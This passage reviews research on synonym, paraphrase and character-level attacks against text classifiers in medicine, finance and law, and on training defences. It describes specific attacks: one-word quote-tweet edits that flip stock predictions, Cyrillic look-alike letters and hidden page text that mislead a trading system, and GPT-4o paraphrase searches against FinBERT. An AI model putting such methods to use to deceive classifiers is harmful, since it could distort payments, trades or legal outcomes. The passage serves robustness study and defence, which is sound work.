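In some tasks, the medical topic should not affect the label. Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, studied a classifier that gives papers labels such as "randomised controlled trial" or "case report", which reviewers of medical evidence use to find studies. The classifier gave one paper on anaesthesia for eye surgery a probability of only 0.452 of being a randomised trial, although the abstract called it a "prospective randomized study". An analysis of each word's influence on the output showed that the eye-surgery terms had drawn weight away from the words describing the method.

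Ming and colleagues altered the medical terms in 33,205 test papers in two ways. Synonym substitution kept the meaning, for example by changing "colorectal cancer" to "large intestine cancer". Concept substitution replaced a term with one that has a different meaning, such as a type of bladder cancer. The correct label stayed the same even then, because a case-control study is still a case-control study whichever cancer it concerns.

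Performance fell as the researchers replaced more terms, and it fell further with new concepts than with synonyms. This is consistent with the classifier using the topic as a clue to the study design. The versions of the classifier performed about equally well when synonyms replaced 30% of the terms, but the differences grew with heavier changes.

Ming and colleagues compared two ways to make the classifier ignore a paper's topic. The first, masking, replaces medical terms with markers for their type, such as "disorder" or "chemical", in half of the training texts. The second adds a small network that predicts the topic from the classifier's internal representation of the text, and training adjusts the classifier to make that prediction harder. They call the second method domain-adversarial training, but it does not use texts altered by an attack.

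The table shows the results of their harshest test, which replaced every identified term with a different concept and also deleted, inserted or swapped words at random. The last column shows the share of the classifier's correct labels that it no longer gave after these changes.

| Training | F1, original texts | F1, altered texts | Correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.668 | 0.573 | 25.4% |
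| Masking | 0.668 | 0.601 | 20.6% |
| Domain-adversarial | 0.671 | 0.576 | 25.3% |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 | 19.9% |

Masking accounted for nearly all of the gain in robustness and did not reduce performance on the original texts. For randomised trials in humans, it roughly halved the fall in F1, from 0.192 to 0.101. Masking every training text worked less well, probably because topics sometimes contain useful information about the study design.

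The test changed the concepts, so the 25.4% is not a success rate for synonyms. The random edits turned one disease name into "Malignant neoplasm of dome urinary IV". Masking is safe here only because the label does not depend on the disease, whereas a classifier that assigns diagnosis codes needs the disease name.

### Why some tests find little effect

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) concludes that models generally tolerate simple synonym swaps but have more trouble with changes in sentence structure. The study altered 100 MedMCQA questions and tested five models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and BioBERT. The share of valid responses fell by 2.4 to 3.2 percentage points with synonyms and by 4.6 to 5.8 points with new sentence structures.

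These figures are weak evidence that synonyms are harmless. They count valid responses, which can still be medically wrong. BioBERT scored 98% on the original questions without any training for the task, which would be implausible if the score measured accuracy on a medical exam. The general claim about synonyms also draws on an earlier 2024 study, in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 kept nearly all of their accuracy when single words were misspelled or replaced. Not every swap was a synonym. One example changed "auscultation" (listening to the body's sounds) to "stethoscope" (the instrument used for it).

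Still, small losses are plausible when nobody searches for damaging words. BBAEG tries many replacements and keeps those that fool the classifier, while Alkaeed's software picks the most similar term without checking its effect. RABBITS also made fixed swaps and found modest average losses, as did the 23-model study on its clinical questions. *ColdDDI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports only modest changes after replacing drug names with synonyms in a test of predicting drug interactions.

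However, Araujo and colleagues more than halved the F1 score for diseases using fixed swaps, without a search. Their model had to label the replaced name itself, whereas an exam question usually describes symptoms and circumstances that help identify the answer. Synonyms are therefore most likely to cause errors when the label depends on one name and the rest of the text offers little help.

Newer models can still make errors when medical terms vary. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini judged whether medical sources supported claims, and overall it agreed with doctors about as well as experts do. But it sometimes rejected a claim because the source used different clinical terms. In one case, it rejected a claim that mentioned "acute rhinosinusitis" because the source discussed the common cold and acute purulent rhinitis, although the doctors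 judged the claim to be supported.

### Who could gain from rewording a record

Billing offers the clearest motive for an attack, because healthcare providers write the notes that justify their own payments. *Fourteen years of manifestations and factors of health insurance fraud, 2006–2020* includes a case in which a provider billed a routine visit before a vasectomy at the highest level of complexity, when the record supported the lowest level at best. *The Evolution of Automated Medical Billing With Artificial Intelligence* describes software that looks for such mismatches by comparing visit notes with billed procedures. A dishonest provider could reword the notes until the software accepted the bill. If the new words were true synonyms, an auditor would find no false statement in the notes, but the bill would still be wrong.

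Insurers may also use models to decide which claims to pay. *Rebirth of Distributed AI* argues that the billions of dollars at stake give many people a reason to influence those decisions. Drug companies could gain too, for instance if a classifier missed reports of side effects. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* names drug companies and healthcare providers as possible attackers. However, its attacks alter the model's instructions or training rather than the wording of a record.

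These sources show motives for attacks but don't document any that used synonyms. The provider in the vasectomy case chose a false billing code and did not need to fool a language model. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks in ophthalmology, gives a hypothetical example of someone exploiting rules that require insurers to cover a procedure. The experiments on synonyms used tweets, published papers and exam questions, and measured wrong answers rather than harm to patients.

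The harm from a wrong label would depend on who checks it. If software discards a report of a side effect, the error could go unnoticed because nobody reads the report again. If the software only decides which reports a specialist reads first, the same error causes a delay. Tests on deployed systems would need to follow the altered texts through those later checks to find out how many errors affect a patient or a payment.

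## Evidence from finance and law

When a classifier's output triggers a trade or sets the price of a loan, researchers can measure an attack's damage in money as well as in wrong labels. The people who write the texts often have a stake in the outcome, as healthcare providers do when their notes justify a bill. Researchers have attacked financial models directly in several studies. There is less evidence from law, and valid synonyms are harder to find in legal language.

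### A tweet with one changed word

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, attacked three models that use recent tweets and prices to predict whether a stock will rise or fall the next day. The data covered 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016 and included 57,533 tweets.

The attack posts a quote tweet that repeats an existing tweet about the stock with one word changed, because Twitter users can't edit other people's tweets. The original stays in the model's input, and the attacker can't change the price data or the tweets from earlier days. One tweet said that details of a demerger at the mining company BHP were "expected to be filled in on Tuesday". Adding a copy with "filled" changed to "exercised" switched the prediction of a model called Stocknet from up to down.

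The attacker must choose which tweet to copy, which word to change and what to replace it with. Xie and colleagues temporarily turn these yes-or-no choices into continuous weights so they can use gradients to find the most damaging combination. Their joint method adjusts all the weights together, while their alternating method searches greedily for the tweet and the word and uses gradients only for the replacement. Both are white-box attacks, which need access to the model that an ordinary Twitter user would not have.

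The table shows the share of correct predictions that each attack changed.

| Target model | Random edits | Joint method | Alternating method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5% | 19.7% |

Changing more tweets or more words strengthened the attack only a little. Replacing the original tweet worked much better than adding a copy, but an outsider can't do that. For FinLSTM, random edits were already about 70% as effective as the joint method, which means much of the damage didn't depend on choosing the right word.

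Even a low attack success rate matters in stock prediction because the task is difficult. Xie and colleagues put the best accuracy for this kind of task at about 60%. If an attack flips 16.8% of such a model's correct predictions and leaves the wrong ones unchanged, accuracy falls to 49.9%, no better than chance.

Many of the swaps may not have been synonyms. The candidates were near neighbours in GloVe, which often aren't synonyms, and the paper reports no human ratings of whether the swaps preserved meaning. In the BHP tweet, for example, "exercised" does not mean "filled". The two words may be close in GloVe because traders fill orders and exercise options.

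### From wrong predictions to lost money

To estimate the financial damage, Xie and colleagues simulated an investor who starts with $10,000 and follows Stocknet's predictions. Each day, the investor divides the money equally among all the stocks that the model predicts will rise, holds them for one day and sells them whatever the price. The investor never bets on a fall, so an attack can do harm by causing the investor to miss a stock that will rise or buy one that will fall.

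After about two years, the portfolio was worth 75% of its starting value without the attack and 43% with it. The paper's 32% additional loss is the difference between these two, or $3,200 of the original $10,000. The attack more than doubled the investor's loss, from $2,500 to $5,700.

An investor would probably have abandoned a strategy that was losing a quarter of its money even without an attack. The simulation also sells everything daily but deducts no trading fees. Xie and colleagues mention transaction costs, but as a reason to exclude days when a stock barely moved. A real trader can't know in advance which days those will be.

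A more serious problem is how the attacker picks targets. The main experiments attack only correct predictions, but an attacker can't tell which predictions are correct without knowing the next day's prices, and someone who knew those prices could make money more easily without the attack. An attacker who targeted every prediction would sometimes turn a wrong one into a right one and help the investor. The paper doesn't say whether the trading simulation attacks every prediction or only the correct ones.

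The attacker would also have to keep posting altered tweets for two years without Twitter removing them or the investor's software filtering them out. The $3,200 figure is therefore better evidence that one-word changes can affect trades than it is of what a real attack would cost.

### A trading system that makes money

*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) describes a more realistic simulation, although its attacks did not use synonyms. The simulated system traded ten large US stocks for 14 months with $1 million, using price forecasts and FinBERT's sentiment ratings of news headlines. The simulation included a fee on each share and slippage, the gap between the price a trader expects and the price they get. Without an attack, the system earned 19.2%, compared with 7.9% for a version that used only price forecasts.

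The attacker could alter headlines about one stock on one day. One attack replaced letters in the company's name with Cyrillic letters that look identical, so the system no longer matched the headline to the stock. The other hid the words "losses and layoffs" in the web page's code, where software would read them but people wouldn't.

Rizvani and colleagues repeated the simulation for every combination of stock and day with news. The Cyrillic letters lowered the final return by an average of 3.67 percentage points and the hidden text by 3.18. The largest drop for both was 17.7 points, after an attack on Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024. Using Cyrillic letters in the next day's NVIDIA headlines raised the return by 4.58 points. One changed decision affects how much money is available for every later trade, so the effect on the final return depends heavily on timing and luck.

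These losses can't be used to estimate losses from synonym attacks. The Cyrillic letters prevented the system from matching 99.1% of the altered headlines to the right stock, a far higher success rate than Xie and colleagues achieved by changing one word.

### Rewording financial news

Some sentiment software only counts words from lists of positive and negative terms, so an attacker can defeat it by replacing a listed word with an unlisted one. *Sentiment spin* (Leippold, 2023) tested this weakness by using the language model GPT-3 to rewrite financial sentences. In the working-paper version, the attack succeeded on nearly 99% of the negative sentences in the Financial PhraseBank, a hand-labelled collection.

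In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Turetken (2024) went on to attack two models built for financial text, FinBERT and FinGPT, with paraphrases from GPT-4o. The study appeared in a journal in 2026, and tommijohnsen's review, *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, describes the method and results in detail.

GPT-4o first writes 25 paraphrases of a sentence. For each one, the attack computes the ratio

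(similarity to the original in GPT-4o's view) / (similarity to the original in the target model's view)

where both similarities come from embeddings. Suppose GPT-4o rates two paraphrases at 0.95, while the target model rates one at 0.93 and the other at 0.60. Their ratios are 1.02 and 1.58, so the attack prefers the second, which the target model treats as a very different sentence. GPT-4o then checks whether the paraphrase keeps the original sentiment, and the attack tries no more than three per sentence. The geometric analysis of FinBERT by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari is a mathematical version of the same idea.

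This attack needs the target model's embeddings, which a service that returns only labels would not reveal, and Leippold and Turetken themselves call it white-box. The review calls it black-box because it uses no gradients.

On the PhraseBank, FinBERT's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 71.0% and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5%. On two other collections, one of tweets and one of news, the attack changed about half of FinBERT's predictions and just over 40% of FinGPT's. FinBERT had already been trained on the PhraseBank sentences, which helps explain its high starting score. The review concludes that such scores measure a model's familiarity with particular phrasings. That may be partly true, but the attack selects the paraphrases most likely to cause errors, so ordinary rewording should reduce accuracy less. GPT-4o also judged its own paraphrases, which is weaker evidence that they are valid than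 ratings by financial readers would be.

Some of the errors came from single words. It is good news when a company's net loss "narrowed" or "fell", but FinBERT labelled the wording with "fell" negative, apparently because that word usually signals bad news. This is a fair synonym swap, although "narrowed" and "fell" are interchangeable only when the subject is something like a loss. FinBERT also labelled a neutral sales forecast negative when the figure was expected "to fall between" two amounts.

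The review attributes other errors to the models' failure to compare figures when words such as "rose" and "up" are missing. Its opening example doesn't fit this explanation. The example replaced a statement that profit "rose 10 percent" with one that profit "increased", with the new figure "up from" the old. The model changed its label from positive to neutral even though the direction was still explicit.

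The kind of error also affects how much money an investor might lose. FinGPT's labels mostly changed from positive to neutral, while FinBERT's more often changed from positive to negative. A trading system might skip a purchase after a neutral label but bet against the stock after a negative one. Two models with the same attack success rate could therefore cause very different losses.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, report a success rate of 93.4% against financial models such as FinBERT. Their attack searches for damaging tokens, and a second component then turns them into fluent sentences. This gives the attack much more freedom than replacing words with synonyms, so the result is weak evidence of how often synonyms alone would succeed.

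### Borrowers, fraud and company reports

In peer-to-peer lending, borrowers describe why they want a loan, and a model can use the description to help predict whether they will repay. Borrowers control this text and gain from a better score. *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring* (Schwab and Kriebel, 2026) found that small, neutral changes to loan descriptions could substantially alter such a model's output. A lender could then charge too little for a risky loan or too much for a safe one. Adversarial training made the models more robust without making their predictions worse. Describing each text by its topics instead of its exact wording also gave more stable results.

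Fraud detection is a less certain case. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) attacked fraud detection and credit scoring models that used tabular data. Changing a number in a table differs from replacing a word, so the results are not evidence about fraud classifiers that read text.

Companies also have a motive to tailor their wording, because investors' software reads their reports and announcements. According to Leippold, companies are already adapting their language and disclosures to suit AI readers. This doesn't have to be deceptive, since a report that software can process easily may also be clearer to people. tommijohnsen points out that anyone with a strong language model could go further and look for wordings that improve a sentiment score. None of these studies documents a company that has used synonyms to fool a classifier.

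### When a synonym changes the law

Words that are close in everyday English can have different legal effects. "The tenant shall repair the roof" normally creates a duty, while "the tenant may repair the roof" gives permission. Under English law, robbery is theft that involves force or the threat of it, so replacing "theft" with "robbery" changes the accusation to a more serious crime. If a contract defines "Goods", changing the word to "products" in one clause can leave it unclear whether the definition still applies.

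Word embeddings often fail to capture these distinctions, and it may be correct for a classifier's prediction to change when "robbery" replaces "theft". Medical researchers can use long lists of equivalent names, but none of the legal tests below used a comparable resource.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge is Power*, asked legal experts which changes to a case description would leave the judgment the same. The experts usually accepted hiding a preposition, except for "of", which can show who owns something, and "for", which can show that a person acted on purpose.

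Whether an altered text is valid also depends on what the classifier is for. Changing "shall" to "may" in a clause about repairs doesn't change its topic, so a classifier that sorts clauses by topic should give the same label, but one that identifies the tenant's duties should change its output. Checking this kind of example takes someone who knows both the law and the labels.

### Attacks on court cases

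*Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems* (Raj and Devi, 2023) provides the most direct legal test. It tries an attack much like TextFooler on three collections of cases. The classifier predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, whether the Indian Supreme Court had accepted at least one petition, and which of 14 areas of law a US Supreme Court case belonged to. The US task tests topic rather than outcome.

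The table shows accuracy before and after the attack. Legal-BERT is a version of BERT trained on legal text. H-BERT splits long documents into overlapping chunks and combines the results.

| Model | European, before | European, after | US, before | US, after | Indian, before | Indian, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 81.2% | 33.1% | 68.3% | 36.4% | 67.2% | 22.6% |
| Legal-BERT | 83.4% | 36.3% | 76.5% | 41.7% | 63.4% | 25.3% |
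| RoBERTa | 79.3% | 36.1% | 71.7% | 41.9% | 71.3% | 38.9% |
| H-BERT | 81.0% | 39.2% | 78.0% | 43.2% | 74.9% | 37.2% |

Legal training gave little protection. After the attack, Legal-BERT was only about three to five points more accurate than BERT.

These results probably overstate the effect of valid synonyms. The attack accepted any text with a sentence similarity of at least 0.5, and Raj and Devi report no check by lawyers or other readers. One of their examples changes "failed to tell" to the ungrammatical "faulted to tell". The original text was also corrupted. It read "He companyld number possibly have failed" where the judge had evidently written "could not". A classifier can hardly learn how "not" affects a sentence from text that replaces it with "number".

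All the models except H-BERT also received only the last 512 word pieces of each case, although the US cases averaged 5,853 words. Edits near the end of a document could therefore change the label regardless of the rest of the text.

Training on altered cases raised H-BERT's accuracy under attack to 69.3% on the European cases, 61.5% on the US cases and 58.3% on the Indian ones. Raj and Devi don't make clear whether they generated new attacks against the retrained model or reused the old examples. Reusing them would make the defence look stronger than it is.

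It is also unclear who could carry out such an attack. Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out that judges prepare the case descriptions in this kind of data, so neither side in a dispute could reword them. But lawyers write their clients' submissions, so a test on those would be more realistic.

### Contract clauses and exam questions

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tested classifiers on contract clauses from company filings in the United States, which have 100 possible labels. They hid words instead of replacing them. Hiding a single word changed 11.3% of Legal-BERT's predictions and 21.1% of those of Longformer, a model designed for long texts. Some of these changes were reasonable. The researchers note that if the hidden word is "vegetables", even a person might not be able to tell that a clause is about agriculture. Hiding a function word is a fairer test, and it changed 6.2% of BERT's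 predictions and 3.5% of Longformer's.

Hiding one word changed less than 1% of the predictions of BERT and Legal-BERT on European human rights cases. The paper's text says that irrelevant changes altered at least 14.4% of Legal-BERT's judgments, but its results show at most 0.5% for these cases. The low figures are compatible with the large drops Raj and Devi found, because a search can change several words and choose the most damaging replacements.

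Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, found that rewording the instruction given to a large language model can have a large effect. Gemini 1.5 Flash classified clauses in online terms of service as fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair. Its accuracy on English clauses rose from 44% to 66% when the instruction told it to focus on users' rights and not to hesitate to choose a strong label. The researchers did not test what happens when a company rewords the clauses themselves.

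One test used BERT to randomly replace about 15% of the words in questions from Swiss law exams. Scores fell for both Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a separate test, inserting random letters did not change Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on English multiple-choice questions, possibly because a misspelled legal term is still recognisable, while replacing a word can change the question's meaning. The word-replacement test therefore can't show whether scores fell because the models are sensitive to synonyms or because they correctly answered a changed question.

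Ioannou and colleagues describe research on robustness in law as limited. None of these legal studies tested document review, in which lawyers use software to find the relevant files for a case. How well such software handles synonyms is still unknown and can't be inferred from results on court judgments.

### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their life. It names adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, and requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to them where appropriate. Providers must also state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The article does not specify which attacks to test or set a maximum attack success rate. It leaves how to measure these properties to benchmarks that the European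 Commission is supposed to encourage.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes scoring people's creditworthiness and helping courts interpret facts and apply the law. It exempts the detection of financial fraud, and it doesn't list stock trading or contract review by private firms. The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, so the binding date for providers is the one in the Act's latest amended text.

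Banking supervisors have approached the problem through general rules on model risk, the risk of losses from relying on a faulty model. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, SR 11-7, in which they told banks to have models checked by people independent of the developers, test how a model behaves over a range of inputs, and keep monitoring it in use. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority set out similar principles in SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024.

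Neither document specifies a test for synonym substitution or a pass mark. A bank that uses such guidance to check a model that classifies loan descriptions has to decide for itself which attack to run, who judges whether the meaning has changed, and how many errors to accept.

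## Training classifiers to resist substitution

A developer whose classifier fails a robustness test can retrain it so that synonyms affect it less. Most methods for doing so approximate the same objective. Let B(x) again be the set of allowed versions of a text x, and y its correct label. Let θ stand for the classifier's parameters and L for the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Training looks for

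min_θ Σ max_{x′ ∈ B(x)} L(θ, x′, y)

where the sum runs over the training texts. The inner step, max, finds the allowed version of each text with the highest loss. The outer step, min, adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those versions. Ordinary training skips the inner step and uses the original texts. If the worst-case loss for a text is below 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, the correct label keeps more than half of the probability under every allowed substitution.

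### Why the inner search is expensive

A typical review has far too many allowed versions to try them all, so developers use an attack to search for a bad version, which may not be the worst. They also have to repeat the search during training, because changing the parameters changes which version is worst.

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, found that TextFooler took 17,268 seconds, nearly five hours, to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews classified by BERT. At that rate, one pass over their 20,000 training reviews would take four days, and training needs several passes. TextFooler's sentence encoder can also use 9 GB of memory, which makes it hard to run the attack and the training on the same processor.

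### Adding altered texts once

Data augmentation takes the least computation because it runs the attack only once. The developer attacks an ordinary classifier, adds the altered texts to the training set with their original labels, and trains again. This assumes that the alterations don't change the correct label and that the retrained classifier will have the same weaknesses as the old one. Augmentation doesn't have to use an attack, as the masking of medical terms showed.

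In their paper on synonym encoding, Wang, Jin and colleagues used PWWS to generate altered texts equal to 10% of the training set. Training on these texts barely helped the older networks on IMDB. Accuracy under a new PWWS attack rose from 4.4% to 5.3% for a convolutional network and from 2.2% to 3.6% for an LSTM. BERT improved more, from 40.7% to 52.2%.

Adding more altered texts to the training data improves robustness up to a point. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) added up to four altered versions of every sentence in SST-2. BERT became more robust with each of the first few versions, but gains levelled off at three or four.

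### Generating new attacks during training

Adversarial training in the stricter sense repeats the attack as the classifier changes. Wang, Yang and colleagues designed their gradient projection method, FGPM, to be fast enough for this. Attacking 200 AG's News texts took 29 seconds with FGPM and 28,203 seconds with PWWS when the target was an LSTM. They could therefore alter every training text using the classifier's current parameters, and trained with the loss

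½ L(x) + ½ L(x′) + ½ ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖

where x′ is the altered text and F gives the scores for all the labels. The last term penalises the classifier for scoring the two versions differently.

The two papers by Wang and colleagues come from the same research group and report the same starting accuracies on AG's News, so their results are easy to compare. The table shows accuracy under the PWWS attack.

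| Training | Convolutional network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.5% | 30.0% |
| Altered texts added once | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| Altered texts regenerated | 77.0% | 84.0% |
| Regenerated, with the penalty on different scores | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The difference is even larger on IMDB, where adding texts only once had almost no effect. In *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Wang and He (2022) found that the full FGPM method raised an LSTM's accuracy under PWWS from 0.2% to 72.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 89.1% to 85.1%.

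Early papers disagreed about adversarial training partly because they used the name for two procedures. Retraining on a small, fixed set of altered texts helped the older networks little, while constantly generating new altered texts during training helped them a great deal. The experiments don't show how much of the difference came from fresh examples and how much from having more of them, since the first procedure altered a tenth as many texts. The AG's News results come from only 200 test texts, but the gaps are too large to be due to chance.

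The method is slow even with a fast attack. One pass over IMDB took 22 minutes for the LSTM, compared with one minute for ordinary training. Wang, Yang and colleagues did not extend the method to BERT.

Yoo and Qi's method, A2T, is fast enough to regenerate altered texts while training BERT. It ranks the words with one gradient computation instead of deleting each in turn, and checks sentence similarity with a smaller model. These changes cut the time for 1,000 reviews to 5,988 seconds. A2T makes one ordinary pass over the training set and then three more, generating new altered texts equal to 20% of the set before each of the three. Using a larger share did not make the classifier more robust on IMDB. SP-Defense also chooses its replacement words during training, but it doesn't require them to be synonyms.

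A2T raised BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB from 94.0% to 94.5%. A variant that took its replacement words from BERT's predictions lowered accuracy to 93.1%. Yoo and Qi suggest that BERT often proposes words that change the meaning, so some of the altered texts no longer match their original labels, and training on them teaches the classifier errors.

### Whether the protection carries over

An attacker may not use the attack the developer trained against. Yoo and Qi tested this case by attacking a BERT model trained with A2T using four other methods, including PSO, which takes synonyms from a dictionary called HowNet. The table shows attack success rates before and after A2T training.

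| Attack | IMDB, before | IMDB, after | Film-review sentences, before | Film-review sentences, after | Yelp, before | Yelp, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T's own attack | 42.9% | 12.7% | 20.9% | 13.2% | 25.4% | 11.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 66.0% | 91.6% | 90.6% | 55.9% | 57.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% | 70.9% | 82.1% | 80.4% | 67.9% | 65.4% |
| BAE | 60.5% | 46.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% | 37.8% | 34.4% |
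| PSO | 43.8% | 16.5% | 81.6% | 73.2% | 40.3% | 26.4% |

On IMDB, the protection from A2T extended to all four attacks. On the other two collections, only PSO became much less successful. Text length doesn't explain this difference, because Yelp reviews are also long. The amount of training text doesn't explain it either, because A2T also had little effect on these attacks on SNLI, a textual entailment collection with 550,000 training items.

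A2T's constraints are strict, so it trains the classifier mainly on close synonyms. Some of TextFooler's remaining successes probably change the text's meaning, and a classifier need not resist those. The table doesn't show how many do, because no human raters judged the retrained models' failures.

A retrained classifier can look much more robust when tested on old adversarial examples than when attacked directly. The retrained BERT correctly labelled 94.0% of the IMDB texts that TextFooler had used to fool ordinary BERT, but when TextFooler attacked the retrained model itself, it succeeded 66.0% of the time. Retraining had fixed most of the known failures, but a new search could still find others.

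The FGPM results appear to carry over better to other attacks. The convolutional network kept 88.0% accuracy on AG's News under four synonym attacks besides FGPM. However, these attacks used the same synonym list as the training, so they differed only in how they searched for damaging combinations of familiar words, which are easier to withstand than new words.

### Moving embeddings instead of words

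The inner search becomes much cheaper if the program can move the embeddings freely instead of choosing real words. Let v(x) be the embeddings of a text and δ a shift added to them. The objective becomes

min_θ Σ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, v(x) + δ, y)

where ε limits the size of the shift. The program builds up the shift in small steps. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ and η is the step size, each step replaces δ with

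δ + η g / ‖g‖

and shortens the result to length ε if it is longer. This needs no synonym list, so the developer doesn't have to guess which words an attacker will use. However, most of the points within distance ε of an embedding correspond to no word, and some real synonyms may lie farther away.

FreeLB, the best-known method of this kind for text, was designed mainly to improve clean accuracy and allows only very small shifts in the embeddings. This explains why several early papers disagreed with others and concluded that moving embeddings does little for robustness. Li, Xu and colleagues removed the limit and found that it had prevented most of the benefit. On AG's News, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler attacks rose from 30.5% with a limit of 0.01 to 45.8% with none.

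Without a limit, the shift can be at most t · η after t steps, so the number of steps determines how far the search can go. The improved version, FreeLB++, takes 30 steps on AG's News and 10 on IMDB. Each step requires another backward pass through the network, so training with 30 steps takes roughly 30 times as much computation. Even more steps lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, probably because the shifted embeddings no longer resembled the original text.

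### Searching among blends of synonyms

Other methods use a synonym list to shape the region they search. For the word at position i, let sᵢ₁, sᵢ₂ and so on be its candidates, including the word itself. The convex hull of their embeddings contains every blend

v̂ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ v(sᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1.

The convex hull of the candidates is the smallest convex region that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around them. Jia and colleagues use a box instead, which includes more unnecessary points but makes it possible to prove that a classifier is robust.

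During training, Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) starts with a random blend of the embeddings of each word and its synonyms. It draws the blend's weights from a Dirichlet distribution, so they are positive and add up to one, and then follows the gradient to a blend that raises the classifier's loss. At prediction time, DNE combines the classifier's outputs for several altered copies of the text.

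Most blends are not words. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, therefore subtract a penalty from the quantity that the search in their method, ASCC, maximises. The penalty is proportional to the entropy of the weights,

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ wᵢⱼ log wᵢⱼ

averaged over the words in the text. Suppose the candidates for "good" are "good", "fine" and "decent". Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a blend with an entropy of about 1.03. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 give "fine" itself, with an entropy of zero. The penalty thus steers the search towards real words. In tests with a convolutional network on IMDB, it raised accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%.

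ASCC worked less well on BERT. It raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2% on IMDB, but clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 77.5%. A classifier that mislabels nearly a quarter of ordinary reviews would be a poor choice unless attacks were common. The search also slows training. Yang, Wang and He measured 100 minutes per pass over IMDB, compared with 11 for ordinary fine-tuning.

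### One code for several synonyms

Synonym encoding removes the differences between synonyms before the text reaches the network. SEM, the method of Wang, Jin and colleagues, goes through the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent word. If a word has no code yet, SEM gives it the code of its closest coded synonym, or uses the word itself as the code if no synonym has one. SEM then gives the same code to the word's uncoded synonyms. If "film", "movie" and "picture" all receive the code "film", swapping them does not change the network's input.

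This method adds almost no computation to training. On IMDB, it raised BERT's accuracy under the PWWS attack from 40.7% to 89.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 89.5%. But accuracy under PWWS was 72.3% when Yang, Wang and He allowed the attacker eight candidate synonyms per word instead of the original four.

The weakness arises because each word can have only one code. "Substantial", for example, belongs to two groups of synonyms that differ in meaning. SEM puts it in one group, so replacing it with a word from the other still changes the network's input.

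Merging all the linked groups would close this gap, but it would also join words that aren't synonyms. Dong and colleagues tried it on IMDB and got 71.3% accuracy with or without an attack, because allowed substitutions no longer changed the input. ASCC scored 82.5% on the original texts and 79.0% under attack.

Wang, Jin and colleagues argue that the lost distinctions matter little. When they replaced a random 10% of the words in AG's News texts with arbitrary words, the accuracy of an ordinary convolutional network fell by only 2.4 points. But a classifier can often recognise the topic of a news item without distinguishing every word. A legal classifier that received the same code for "theft" and "robbery" could not use those words to tell the charges apart.

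Yang, Wang and He keep synonyms distinct by giving each word its own embedding. Their method, FTML, adds a term to the training loss that pulls each word towards its synonyms and pushes it away from randomly chosen words. With FTML, BERT's accuracy on IMDB was 91.3% on clean text and 81.2% under the PWWS attack. A pass over the training data took only one minute longer than usual. FTML needs whole words, so they had to expand BERT's vocabulary from 30,522 entries to 59,734. The attacker and the defender used the same synonym list in these tests.

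### The 2021 comparison

Li, Xu and colleagues compared these families of defences under the shared attack limits described earlier. The attacker drew synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings, while defences that needed a synonym list took near neighbours from ordinary GloVe embeddings. The table shows BERT's accuracy with the defences discussed so far, except synonym encoding, which the comparison did not include.

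| Defence | AG's News, clean | AG's News, TextFooler | AG's News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
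| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

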